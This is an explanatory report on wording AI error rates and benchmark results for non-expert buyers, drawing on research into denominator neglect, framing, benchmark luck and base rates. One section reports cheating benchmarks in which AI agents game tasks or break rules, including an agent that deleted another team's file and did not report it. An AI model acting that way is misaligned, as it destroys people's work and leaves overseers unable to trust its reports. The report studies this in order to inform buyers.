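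Writing "2 in 100" instead of "2%" would not settle any of this. A better statement would name the cases and what counts as an error:

> We tested the chatbot on 1,000 questions that residents had asked. 20 of its 1,000 answers (2 in 100) contained at least one statement that contradicted the council's guidance. At 300 questions a day, we would expect about 6 such answers a day.

An officer can now see that the rate refers to answers, that real residents asked the questions, and what the testers treated as wrong. They can also ask how many of the 20 errors concerned housing, and whether any would have cost a resident money. The figure of 6 wrong answers a day is an average, so the town might see 2 on one day and 10 on another. The error rate may also be higher in live use than in the test.

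The medical evidence is little help in predicting how the daily count of wrong answers would affect the officers' sense of risk. In one moderately credible experiment in Making Numbers Meaningful, adding a very long interval (one case every 3,500 years) to a 1-in-X risk made the threat seem smaller, while adding a shorter interval had no effect. For now, the best reason to include the count is that a town that expects 6 wrong answers a day can work out whether it has the staff to find and correct them.

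## Why do counts of failures mislead when the number of trials is overlooked?

Suppose two sellers send the town their test results. System A gave 9 harmful answers in 300 tests, and system B gave 20 in 1,000. An officer who compares 9 with 20 will prefer A. But at A's rate, 1,000 tests would produce 30 harmful answers, so B is the safer system on these figures. (The gap could still be luck. If the systems were equally safe, tests of these sizes would show a gap at least this wide about 30% of the time.)

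The officer's mistake is denominator neglect, which means focusing on the number of bad outcomes and giving too little weight to the number of cases they came from. Psychologists have mostly studied it through ratio bias, the tendency to see a chance as greater when it is expressed in larger numbers, so that 10 in 100 seems more likely than 1 in 10. Their experiments used beans, marbles and diseases rather than AI failures.

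### Beans in two bowls

*Conflict Between Intuitive and Rational Processing* (Denes-Raj and Epstein, 1994) describes the best-known experiment, in which people were offered $1 each time they drew a red jelly bean. They could draw from a small bowl with 1 red bean in 10 or a large bowl with several red beans in 100. According to *Innumeracy and incentives* (Dale, Rudski and colleagues, 2007), 61% chose the large bowl when it held 9 red beans, and 40% still chose it when it held 7. *Graphical Depiction of Statistical Information Improves Gambling-Related Judgments* notes that some people in experiments of this kind pick the large bowl even though they know the small one gives better odds.

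Researchers then found similar effects with health risks. Lefebvre, Vieider and Villeval (2009), in *The Ratio Bias Phenomenon*, describe a 1997 study by Yamagishi in which people judged cancer riskier when told that it killed 1,286 people in 10,000 than when told it killed 24.14 in 100, although the second rate is nearly twice the first. In another study they cite, cancer seemed riskier when described as killing 36,500 people a year than 100 a day, which is the same rate. Likewise, a chatbot's seller could report 6 wrong answers a day, while a critic could report the same rate as 2,190 a year.

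Yamagishi's result may be partly due to participants forgetting the denominator. They saw it only at the start of each session, as Pighin, Savadori and colleagues (2011) point out in *The 1-in-X Effect on the Subjective Assessment of Medical Probabilities*.

The bean experiments may also exaggerate the bias, because the large bowl was never the better choice, so careless choices of it looked like ratio bias. Dale and colleagues corrected for this by having US college students choose between two urns on a screen 300 times, with the large urn giving the better odds in about half of the rounds. Students chose the large urn 41% of the time when the small one was better, and the small urn about 25% of the time when the large one was better. The bias was real, but much of the 41% was probably ordinary error. Paying students 5 or 10 cents per win made their choices more accurate overall but did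 not reduce the bias. The bias did shrink by about a third between the first and second halves of the session.

Lefebvre and colleagues doubt that ratio bias matters at all. In their first experiment, 166 volunteers at a Dutch university chose anonymously, and only 23% preferred 9 in 100 to 1 in 10. In their second, they offered everyone real money, shuffled the order of the choices and counted errors in both directions. Random error could then explain the remaining preference for the large urn, and they concluded that earlier methods had created the effect. Passerini, Macchi and Bagassi (2012), in *A methodological approach to ratio bias*, also blame the method, arguing that the standard wording leads people to overlook the possibility that the two ratios are equal.

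The true effect is therefore probably much smaller than the 61% suggests, at least for people who compare two complete ratios with money at stake. City employees scoring proposals have less reason to be careful, and a news story may give them a count of failures without the number of trials.

### Why the numerator gets the attention

One explanation, according to *An indirect debiasing method*, is that people who need to judge a probability tend to judge something easier instead, in this case the number of winning beans. This fits the people who chose the large bowl against their better judgment, because knowing the odds doesn't remove the appeal of seeing more red beans.

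The psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd offer another explanation. They argue that people remember the gist of a number (a few, a lot, more than the other one) alongside its exact value, and tend to reason with the gist. The gist of "9 harmful answers" and "20 harmful answers" is that B had more. On this view, the officer may understand ratios and still lose track of the totals that the 9 and the 20 came from.

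People may also make this mistake because dividing takes effort. Comparing 9 with 20 is easy, while comparing 9 in 300 with 20 in 1,000 takes some arithmetic. Effort is a plausible explanation for the officer's error, but it explains the bean results less well, because Lefebvre and colleagues report that people kept choosing the large bowl even when the experimenters told them the probabilities.

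In *Confidence judgments during ratio comparisons reveal a Bayesian bias*, Alonso-Diaz and Cantlon propose that people treat a ratio as more certain when it is made up of larger numbers. This is partly reasonable, since 1,000 tests give a more precise estimate of a failure rate than 300 do. The mistake would be to think the rate from 1,000 tests is higher because it is more certain.

### Why 1 in 200 looks bigger than 5 in 1,000

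Pighin and colleagues found that the same risk can seem larger when written as 1 in 200 than as 5 in 1,000, the opposite of what would happen if people simply ignored denominators. They asked 63 women at an Italian maternity ward to imagine a trip to Kenya with a malaria risk written in one of these two ways. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who read "1 in 200" rated the probability at 3.8 on average and their worry at 5.2, compared with 3.1 and 4.2 for those who read "5 in 1,000". The researchers named this the 1-in-X effect.

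Six further experiments tested the limits of the effect. It appeared with hepatitis A, and with a pregnancy risk written as 1 in 12 or 10 in 120. It did not appear when neither version had a numerator of 1, as with 3 in 48 and 10 in 160. This suggests that the "1" matters more than the size of the denominator. Asking people to picture drawing a red ball from a jar did not remove the effect. In a separate check, 56 Italian doctors rated 1 in 200 and 5 in 1,000 identically.

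Sirota, Juanchich and colleagues (2014), in *Decisive Evidence on a Smaller-Than-You-Think Phenomenon*, ran five replications, three of which found no significant difference. When they pooled these with the original results, covering 1,131 people, the average rating was 0.42 standard deviations higher for 1-in-X, a clear but modest effect. The effect was no stronger among people with low numeracy.

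A higher risk rating for the 1-in-X format could mean that 1-in-X exaggerates the risk or that the other format makes it seem smaller than it is. The experiments in *1-in-X bias*, with 975 adults, help to settle this because some of the experiments asked for numerical estimates. People overestimated the true probability more with 1-in-X, so it is the worse format for calibration.

The effect on decisions is less consistent. In the 975-person study, the 1-in-X format also changed what people said they would do. Pighin, Bogani and colleagues (2024) found in *The effect of the 1-in-X numerical format on choices* that it altered choices between a gamble and a certain loss, but not when one option was clearly better value. In two experiments with 1,318 people, reported in *There is a 1 in 10 chance of catching Ebola* (2025), the format raised judgments of likelihood for both mild and severe outcomes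 but did not change yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to accept a treatment. The format may therefore affect buyers most when they are nearly undecided.

The effect may reverse for common events. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From numerical to empathy*, asked 60 health professionals what guaranteed sum they would value as much as a gamble. Compared with counts out of 100, chances written as "1 in X" led them to overvalue gambles with a small chance of winning and undervalue those with a large chance. This is weak evidence about risk ratings because the sample was small, the answers were sums of money, and the researchers were also testing the effect of a promised gift. Rates between 50% and 100% also need odd expressions such as "1 in 1.25", which sellers are unlikely to print.

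It is still unclear why a numerator of one has this effect. In *Understanding the 1-in-X format effect in risk communication*, Savadori and Pighin (2025) tested the idea, described in the previous section, that "1 in 100 people" brings a real person to mind. Several of their ten experiments tested it, and they found no support for it. People did not report more empathy after reading 1-in-X, and asking them to take the patient's perspective did not change the effect. They did find 1-in-X easier to picture and to match with real-life examples, which Savadori and Pighin take as the explanation. But using a disease that people could recall more easily did not change the size of the effect, so this ease may not be its cause.

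*Numerical format and public perception of foreign immigration growth rates* may be the most relevant study for AI. It found the 1-in-X effect with immigration figures, so the effect is evidently not confined to illness. If it extends to chatbots, a seller who reports errors in "1 in 50 answers" will look worse than a rival who reports the same rate as "20 in 1,000".

### Giving both rates the same denominator

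The simplest remedy is to give the officer both failure rates per 1,000 tests, 30 for A and 20 for B. Matching denominators help people calculate, as the previous section noted. The remedy should work whichever explanation of denominator neglect is right, because the officer has no division to do, and an officer who looks only at the numerators will still pick the safer system.

Converting A's result to "30 in 1,000" suggests that A's seller ran 1,000 tests. Writing "9 of 300 tests, or 30 per 1,000" would be fairer because it shows the size of the test. Even with a shared denominator, the results aren't comparable if A's seller used harder questions than B's.

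The choice of denominator may affect how alarming both systems look. Lefebvre and colleagues cite a study by Pinto and others in which people accepted less health risk when they saw cases in 1,000 rather than cases in 100. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* found only a small gap between those two formats. Compared with a percentage, the same risk seemed 11 points higher as a count out of 100, 13 points higher as a count out of 1,000 and 30 points higher as 1 in X. Unlike most results in the previous section, these show a difference between percentages and ordinary frequencies. For a town comparing sellers, the systems' ranking matters more than how alarming they look, and a shared denominator preserves that ranking.

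### Icon arrays and animations

An icon array shows the unaffected cases as well as the affected ones, so readers can see the denominator. For A and B, it could be two grids of 1,000 small squares, with 30 coloured in one and 20 in the other.

Pighin and colleagues tested whether such a picture would remove the 1-in-X effect. They gave 192 adults a pregnancy risk of 1 in 10 or 10 in 100, with or without the picture. Without it, the average ratings on an 11-point scale were 7.4 for 1 in 10 and 5.6 for 10 in 100. With it, they were 5.9 and 6.0. The picture seems to have lowered the inflated rating for 1 in 10. But the key statistical test passed the usual threshold only in its one-tailed form, which is easier to pass because it counts a difference in just one direction. A repeat with more people could easily find a smaller benefit.

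Claims about denominator neglect itself are often stated more firmly than this. Nguyen (2026), in *Beyond Fracture Probability*, writes that icon arrays reduce it and improve understanding even among people with very low numeracy. However, the article presents a bone-health tool containing icon arrays and summarises earlier research on them without adding a new test. The medical review strongly supports icon arrays for showing probabilities in general, not for reducing denominator neglect.

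Arrays of dots can also make a risk look negligible. Fansher, Walls and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative visualizations*, describe an earlier study in which one dot among a million represented the risk of a serious side effect from a COVID-19 vaccine. People who saw it were much less worried, as intended. The picture is fair for a person who has a few injections. But a chatbot that fails seriously once in a million answers would produce about ten serious failures in ten million answers, which one dot in a grid does not convey.

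*Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability* (Ancker, Benda and Zikmund-Fisher, 2024) found no consistent advantage over static pictures in the 24 studies, out of 181 on graphics in the review, that used movement or interaction. The designs let people spin a dial to experience the odds, scattered coloured figures at random, revealed them in stages or asked readers to draw the chart themselves. Several studies found gains over numbers alone, but those gains may have come from having any picture at all. In some studies people did worse with the animated versions than with static ones, and one exercise in which people drew their own graph left them less able to choose the best treatment. A seller's animated dashboard may hold an officer's attention, but there is little reason to expect it to improve the officer's judgment more than a printed grid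 would.

### One bad story beside the statistics

A single vivid case is an extreme form of the same problem, because it describes one outcome and often omits the number of trials. Line, Jaramillo and colleagues (2024), in *Anecdotes impact medical decisions even when presented with statistical information*, tested whether statistics prevent such cases from swaying people. They told participants about an invented trial in which vitamin B-12 injections relieved chronic headaches for 87.3% of 1,000 patients. Some participants also read about Jamie, a patient in the trial whose headaches had continued. The statistics already counted Jamie among the 127 patients for whom the treatment had failed, but participants who read the story rated the injections as less effective than those who saw only the statistics. Adding a story about a patient who got better to the statistics did not change the ratings,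 and reading both stories did not reliably reverse the effect of the negative one.

In a larger experiment with 1,539 people, Line and colleagues added an icon array and circled one of its figures to show that the story came from within the trial. The array raised people's ratings of the treatment, but the negative story lowered them by about as much with the array as without it, so the array and the story seem to have affected ratings independently.

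The final experiment came closer to real decisions by giving 1,408 people actual patient leaflets on epidurals, hormonal contraceptive coils and a test for human papillomavirus. Some people first read a real patient's account of a bad experience. The accounts still lowered ratings, but by much less, and hardly at all for the test. Icon arrays had little effect, perhaps because they were a small part of a long leaflet. The accounts described pain and other side effects, so readers could reasonably give them some weight.

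Studies comparing anecdotes with statistics have had mixed results. Fansher and colleagues summarise one meta-analysis in which statistics did more to change people's beliefs, while anecdotes did more to change what they intended to do. In another, anecdotes were more persuasive when the consequences were severe or when people were deciding for themselves rather than for others. A frightening story may therefore sway a parent choosing an AI homework tutor more than a council officer choosing a chatbot for the town, though no experiment has compared them.

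Buyers usually hear stories about AI failures without learning how many times the system was used. An officer who hears about the New York chatbot's advice to landlords learns how serious an error can be, but not how often the chatbot made one. Unlike Jamie's case, such a story can contain new information, such as a kind of failure that the seller never tested for. A chatbot that gives one landlord a wrong answer may also give it to every landlord who asks. The officer should therefore take the story seriously, but not infer a failure rate from it.

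A count of press reports does not show how often a chatbot gives harmful answers. Suppose the press has reported 12 harmful answers from a chatbot that has given 3 million answers, and 3 from another that has given 50,000. The first has four times as many reports, but its reported rate is 4 per million, against 60 per million for the second. Both rates are probably too low, because many harmful answers never reach a journalist, and the comparison may be skewed if the more popular chatbot attracts more scrutiny. A buyer can ask each seller how many answers the system has given, how users report bad ones and how many reports have come in. The buyer can also put the question from a reported incident to the current version and see whether it still gives the harmful answer.

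## How does the wording of a comparison change which system looks better?

Sellers can describe the same test results accurately and still give buyers different impressions of how much better one system is. Suppose chatbot A gives 20 wrong answers to 1,000 questions and chatbot B gives 10. B's seller can write that B makes half as many mistakes, while A's seller can write that the two differ by one percentage point, or that A is 98% accurate and B 99%. Medical researchers have tested the same choices of wording in comparisons of treatments and found that some make a difference look much larger than others do.

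### Half as many errors, or one point fewer

"Half as many mistakes" is a relative difference, and it leaves out the baseline, the rate from which the improvement starts. The same phrase fits three very different purchases:

| Wrong answers in 1,000 (A, B) | Relative difference in errors | Absolute difference | Accuracy (A, B) | Wrong answers avoided by choosing B, at 300 questions a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
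| 200, 100 | Half as many | 10 points | 80%, 90% | 30 a day |
| 20, 10 | Half as many | 1 point | 98%, 99% | 3 a day |
| 2, 1 | Half as many | 0.1 points | 99.8%, 99.9% | About 2 a week |

A town might pay much more for B in the top row, but it probably shouldn't in the bottom row unless the errors are serious.

Readers tend to respond more strongly to relative figures than to absolute ones. Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, drew on more than 100 studies from the Making Numbers Meaningful review to examine how people respond when comparing probabilities. Saying that a treatment "cuts the risk in half" influenced people more than saying that it lowers the risk by 2%. Professional purchasers of health services also respond to relative figures.

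Absolute differences can also mislead, because a percentage can be read in two ways. If system A has a 4% error rate and system B's seller promises a "2% reduction", B's error rate could be 2% (two percentage points lower) or 3.92% (lower by 2% of 4%). Writing "percentage points" removes the ambiguity for readers who know the term, and giving both error rates removes it for everyone.

The companion paper complicates the case against relative differences. In *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2025) examined 53 findings on whether people could find, recall, rank or calculate differences, and graded most of the evidence weak or insufficient. In one highly credible experiment, people were better at picking the most effective option when they saw relative rather than absolute reductions. In another, showing the relative reduction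 alone worked better than showing the two rates it came from, with or without the reduction.

These results are weaker support for B's seller than they appear, because the correct response in such a test is that one option beats another, so a wording that exaggerates every difference will score well. A high score doesn't show that people know how much better the option is. When experimenters asked people to work out the size of a difference, they did better with a pair of percentages (10% die without the treatment and 5% with it) than with a baseline and a relative reduction (10% die, and the treatment halves that). The evidence for this is also weak, but the officers need the size of the gap to decide whether B is worth its price.

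The choice between relative and absolute differences may matter less when readers see both rates. In a small experiment, students who saw pairs of rates did about equally well at spotting the largest benefit whether the researchers added the absolute or the relative difference. Another experiment found that giving the baseline rate with an absolute difference worked better than giving it with a relative one, but Benda and colleagues consider a single finding of moderate credibility too little to settle the question.

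Medical reports sometimes use a third measure, the number needed to treat, which is how many people must take a drug for one of them to benefit. The equivalent for B is that the town avoids one wrong answer for every 100 questions it asks B instead of A. People who were given numbers needed to treat were worse at choosing the best option than people who were given relative reductions.

One of the few strong results concerns arithmetic. In four highly credible findings, people calculated more accurately with counts such as "25 in 100" and "5 in 100" than with percentages or 1-in-X figures. A fifth, from a small study, showed no difference between counts and percentages. Benda and colleagues note that it is best not to make readers calculate at all, so a seller should print the subtraction as well as the two rates:

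> On the same 1,000 questions, A gave 20 wrong answers and B gave 10. That is 10 fewer in 1,000, or 1 percentage point.

Officers should also watch for a seller who switches between relative and absolute differences. For example, a seller comparing B with A might say, "B halves wrong answers and refuses only one more question in 100." If A gives 2 wrong answers and 1 refusal per 100 questions, and B gives 1 wrong answer and 2 refusals, B has halved one problem and doubled the other, and both rates have changed by one percentage point. Charts can mislead in a similar way. People reacted more strongly to charts that showed only the affected cases than to charts that showed everyone, so 20 red squares beside 10 will look more dramatic than the same squares inside two grids of 1,000.

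### "97% correct" or "3% wrong"

A writer can also change how a system looks by choosing whether to report its successes or its failures. Psychologists call this gain and loss framing. In the best-known experiment, from 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. 72% chose the certain programme. Another group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Either 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. This time 78% chose the gamble. People seem to avoid risk when protecting a gain and accept it when trying to escape a loss.

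The typical framing effect is smaller than that reversal suggests. In 1998 Anton Kühberger pooled 136 papers on framing and risky choices, with nearly 30,000 participants, and found a small to moderate overall effect that varied a lot with the design of the experiment.

In 1982, Barbara McNeil and colleagues found a framing effect when they asked patients, doctors and business students to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Surgery carried a risk of dying in hospital but gave better odds of being alive five years later. When told how many patients survived, 18% of participants preferred radiation, compared with 44% when told how many died. The effect was as large among doctors as among patients.

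Irwin Levin and Gary Gaeth (1988) labelled the same ground beef either "75% lean" or "25% fat", and people rated it more favourably under the first label. The effect was smaller among people who had tasted the beef. This experiment is a better guide to chatbot brochures than the disease problem, because brochures rarely offer a choice between a sure thing and a gamble. By analogy, "97% correct" should make a chatbot look better than "3% wrong". Trying the product should weaken this effect, but city staff who must sign a contract before they can use a system don't get a trial.

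The frame also changes how far apart two systems look to a buyer. A chatbot that is 97% correct and another that is 98% correct seem nearly the same, while "3% wrong" and "2% wrong" differ by a third. Consistent with this, Benda and colleagues report a highly credible finding that people picked the better treatment more often when they saw death rates than when they saw survival rates. A version that gave deaths, survivors and the relative reduction also beat survival rates alone, though that evidence is weak. Sellers of mediocre chatbots therefore have an incentive to talk about accuracy, and the seller of the best one has an incentive to talk about errors. Printing both figures, as in "97 right and 3 wrong in 100", prevents sellers from choosing the frame that favors them.

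We can only predict that officers buying a chatbot would respond as these participants did, because the classic framing studies were about a disease, a cancer and beef. An officer choosing for a town feels less dread than a patient and has more time, which might weaken the effects, but also knows less about normal error rates, which might strengthen them. A fairly inexpensive experiment could settle this. Researchers could give officers the same two test results in different wordings, then ask how many wrong answers each chatbot would give in 1,000 and how much more they would pay for the better one. The first question would show whether the wording distorted their estimates, and the second whether it changed the purchase.

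### Five times as often, or 3.3 points

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public record of safety tests on AI models. One of its benchmarks measures how often an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks, not just answers questions) cheats to complete ordinary work. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra a score of 0.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 4.1%, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. A journalist or a salesperson could compare the two in several ways:

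| Wording | Likely impression |
|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 cheats about five times as often as Astra | Astra is in a different class |
| Astra cheats 80% less often than Fable 5.2 | Choosing Astra removes most of the problem |
| The two rates differ by 3.3 percentage points | The gap is small |
| 99.2% of Astra's runs and 95.9% of Fable 5.2's were free of cheating | Both are nearly clean |
| In 1,000 runs, Astra would cheat in 8 and Fable 5.2 in 41 | Astra is better, and both sometimes cheat |

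The last wording is the most useful because it gives both rates and so shows the gap between them, but a buyer still needs to know how many runs the rates are based on.

Faisal reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times, which is a small number for such a rare event. Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, has a confidence interval (the range of rates reasonably compatible with the results) from 1.2% to 7.8%. If Astra's true rate were 0.8%, Opus 5.5 could be cheating anywhere from about one and a half to nearly ten times as often. Astra's own rate is uncertain too, so "five times" is only a rough estimate. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 62.8%, and its gap from the other two is too large for this uncertainty to explain.

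The wording should also make clear what a percentage is a percentage of. Gray Swan defines its score as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios. Faisal's article describes Astra as cheating in 0.8% "of scenarios", which would be a fifth of one scenario. The average also doesn't show how the cheating is spread across scenarios. An agent that cheats in 4% of its runs on every scenario scores 4%, and so does an agent that always cheats on one scenario and never on the other 24. The second agent would be useless to a firm whose work resembles that one scenario, though other buyers would find no fault with it.

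The score's relevance also depends on how closely the test resembles the buyer's task. In one of Faisal's examples, a user asked an agent to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it. A town that wants an agent to tidy its case records has reason to worry about that. If the town only wants a chatbot to answer questions about rubbish collection, the score is much less useful for judging the risk of a wrong answer. The percentage also counts every instance of cheating equally, whether the agent gamed a scoring program or destroyed someone's work.

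A second test shows how much the rate depends on the task. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran each model 475 times on cybersecurity exercises and counted any action that broke the rules or went outside the task as cheating. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus. These rates can't be ranked with Gray Swan's scores, because the models, the tasks and the definition of cheating all differ. But a buyer can check whether chance could explain the gaps between these four models, because the number of runs is known. If GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were equally prone to cheat and the runs were independent, a gap at least as wide as theirs would appear more than half the time. If GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.7 Opus were equally prone to cheat, a gap as wide as theirs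 would appear only about 2% of the time.

A buyer should also look beyond the headline benchmark. Faisal notes that Google's newest models, which did worse than Astra on cheating, were among the strongest at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. The town would have to decide which of these hazards it is more exposed to before it could use either ranking.

### When the top score is partly luck

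Benchmark scores vary by chance because every benchmark is a sample of possible tasks. If ten chatbots would each answer exactly 90% of all residents' questions correctly, and a tester gives each one a different sample of 500 questions, the highest score will average about 92% and the lowest about 88%. The top scorer wins by luck, and its score overstates its accuracy on residents' questions. Statisticians call this overstatement the winner's curse, and it gets worse when there are many closely matched competitors or few tasks.

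*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much luck has inflated the top score on 14 benchmarks by simulating slightly different sets of tasks. For SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software engineering tasks, the researchers drew 268 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and ranked all 173 entries again. They did this 5,000 times, each time comparing the new winner's score on the drawn tasks with its score on the full set. The estimate is the average amount by which the first score exceeded the second, scaled to the size of the full benchmark.

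In their snapshot from early 2026, two systems tied for first place on SWE-bench Verified with 79.2%. Xu and colleagues put the inflation at 0.9 points, which lowers both scores to 78.3%. This small correction matters because the leaders were so close together. The top score on this benchmark rose 13 times during 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Some of the records that sellers announced may therefore have been due to luck.

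The ranking was less stable than the scores. Across the redraws, each of the tied leaders came first about 30% of the time, and the third-placed system came first 26% of the time. Xu and colleagues group systems into a tier when the ranges of ranks they could plausibly hold all include the same rank. Thirteen systems share the leading tier if each range covers 80% of the redraws, and 24 share it if a more cautious analyst uses 95%. Systems in the same tier may not be equally good, but 500 tasks are too few to put them in order.

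The other benchmarks varied widely:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Top score | Top score after adjustment | Systems sharing the leading tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, following instructions | 50 | 86.8% | 82.9% | 19 of 81 |
| Tau2, airline customer service | 50 | 69.0% | 65.9% | 5 of 7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 79.2% | 78.3% | 13 of 173 |
| WildBench | 988 | 79.8% | 79.7% | 2 of 63 |
| Tau2, telecoms customer service | 114 | 98.2% | 98.1% | 1 of 7 |

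Across all 14, the overstatement ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and several models shared the leading tier on 12. Among the customer service tests, which are the nearest to a council chatbot, the airline test barely separates the top five systems, while the telecoms test has a clear winner. A buyer can't tell from the ranks alone whether there is a clear winner, and a large number of tasks doesn't guarantee one.

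Xu and colleagues checked their correction by splitting each benchmark in half, choosing the winner on one half and scoring it again on the other. The winner's score fell by an average of 2.38 points, and the correction reduced the error to 0.73. This is good evidence that the correction works on average, though it can overcorrect or undercorrect on a particular leaderboard. It accounts only for luck in the choice of tasks, not for developers tuning a model to the benchmark or for variation between runs of the same model.

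It therefore makes sense for buyers to treat the leading tier as a shortlist and choose within it on price, language or fit. The Amsterdam employees, by contrast, expected raw scores to push them towards the top scorer. Medical researchers have tried to teach readers when to ignore a gap. In one experiment that Benda and colleagues reviewed, women read a short explanation headed "When is a difference really a difference?" It contrasted a millimetre's slip in surgery, which matters, with a millimetre's difference in two people's heights, which doesn't. Those who read it were better at recognising two similar risks as approximately equal, whereas adding a bar chart didn't help. One moderately credible finding is too little to rely on, but leaderboard operators could easily test a similar note.

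The same caution applies to the town's own test. Even if A and B were equally accurate, asking each 1,000 questions would produce a gap at least as wide as 20 wrong answers against 10 about 8% of the time. The town would need to ask each chatbot about 2,300 questions to have an 80% chance of telling a 98% accurate one from a 99% accurate one by the usual statistical standard.

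## Can non-experts work out what an alarm from an AI system means?

Many AI products sold to offices raise alarms about fraudulent invoices, copied essays or signs of disease. The person who receives an alarm wants to know how likely it is to be right, but can't work that out from the detection rate in the seller's brochure alone. They also need to know how often the product raises false alarms and how common the problem is. In experiments, most people can't combine these three rates correctly, even with help.

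### A tool that catches 90% of fraud

Suppose the town receives 10,000 invoices a year, 100 of them fraudulent, and a seller offers a tool that "catches 90% of fraud". The value of an alarm depends on three rates. The base rate of fraud is 1%. The true positive rate, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of fraudulent invoices that the tool flags, here 90%. The false positive rate is the share of honest invoices that it flags by mistake, here 5%. (Medical reports usually give the other side of this figure, the 95% of honest cases that a test correctly leaves alone, and call it specificity.) Over a year, the tool would sort the invoices like this:

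| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |

Only 90 of the 585 flagged invoices, about 15%, are fraudulent. The seller's claim is still true, because the tool catches 90 of the 100 frauds. But honest invoices outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to 1, so the 5% of honest invoices that the tool wrongly flags far outnumber the 90% of fraudulent ones that it catches.

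Bayes' rule is the general formula for this calculation. With P for probability and an upright bar for "given", it is:

P(fraud | flag) = P(flag | fraud) × P(fraud) ÷ [P(flag | fraud) × P(fraud) + P(flag | honest) × P(honest)]

With the tool's figures, the probability that an alarm is correct is (0.90 × 0.01) ÷ (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99), or about 0.15. In counts per 10,000 cases, the same calculation is 90 ÷ (90 + 495).

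An alarm that is right 15% of the time can still be worth having. Staff who check the 585 flagged invoices will find 90 of the 100 frauds without opening the other 9,415, and an unflagged invoice has only about a 1 in 940 chance of being fraudulent. But if the town treats a flag as proof, it will wrongly stop payment on 495 honest invoices.

### The same tool in a different town

The 15% depends on the town as well as the tool. With the same true and false positive rates, the share of correct flags changes with the amount of fraud:

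| Fraudulent invoices in 10,000 | Frauds flagged | Honest invoices flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 500 | 2% |
| 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |

A seller who demonstrates the tool on a file where half the invoices are fraudulent can truthfully report that 95% of its flags were right. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) makes the same point about software that detects AI-written essays. If a detector flags 95% of AI-written essays and 5% of human-written ones, about 16% of its flags are right when 1% of essays are AI-written, and 95% are right when half are.

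The effect also appears with medical AI. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, a meta-analysis of tools that look for bleeding in brain scans, estimates that about 50 to 61% of alerts are right among general emergency patients. The share is higher in groups where bleeding is more common, such as people with head injuries.

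People who give too little weight to how common something was before the alarm are showing base rate neglect. In 1972 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave two groups the same evidence with different base rates, and the groups' answers were indistinguishable. Hoffrage, Hafenbrädl and Bouquet (2015) describe that study and the long dispute it started in *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers*. Experts make the mistake too. *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies* found some base rate neglect in many surgeons' answers to written cases. In one case, a patient had a 5% chance of a broken wrist bone before a scan that detects 85% of breaks and wrongly reports a break in 25% of healthy wrists. A positive scan raises the chance to only about 15%.

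### Linked counts instead of percentages

In 1995 Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage tested whether people fail at these problems because of the form the numbers take. They rewrote the problems in natural frequencies, linked counts from a single group of cases. In the invoice example, 100 of 10,000 invoices would be fraudulent, and the tool would flag 90 of those 100 and 495 of the 9,900 honest ones. The share of correct answers in their study rose from 16% to 46% without any teaching.

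Natural frequencies include the base rate, so rewriting percentages as counts out of 100 does not produce them. A seller who writes "flags 90 in 100 fraudulent invoices and 5 in 100 honest ones" still leaves out how common fraud is. A shared denominator helps a buyer compare two chatbots, but here it is misleading because 5 looks small beside 90. If 100 of 10,000 invoices are fraudulent, the officer will face 495 wrong flags and 90 right ones.

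Later studies confirmed that natural frequencies help, but usually found lower success rates. McDowell and Jacobs's meta-analysis of 35 studies, summarised in *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions*, found that on average 4% of people solved the problems with percentages and 24% with natural frequencies. Results vary widely. In *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, medical students' success rate rose from 7% to 45%. In *Improving patient understanding of prenatal screening tests*, almost nobody understood the results when they were given as percentages and almost 30% did when they were given as counts, yet people rated the two versions as about equally useful. A seller who asked customers which version they found more useful would therefore learn very little about which one they understood.

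Hoffrage and colleagues ran the test that comes closest to the work of a purchasing office. They gave 259 business students and 181 executives short problems about suppliers, auctions, quality control and a tax audit. Overall, 20% of answers were right when the problems used percentages and 39% when they used natural frequencies. Executives gained less, from 27% to 36%, a difference that could be due to chance. Hoffrage and colleagues suggest that executives may estimate from experience while students calculate, but call this highly speculative.

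Natural frequencies increased the number of people who got the answer exactly right, but they did not bring the others any closer to it. With natural frequencies, wrong estimates were off by 26 percentage points on average, compared with 25 points with percentages. This matters because an officer deciding whether to trust a flag needs a roughly correct figure more than an exact one.

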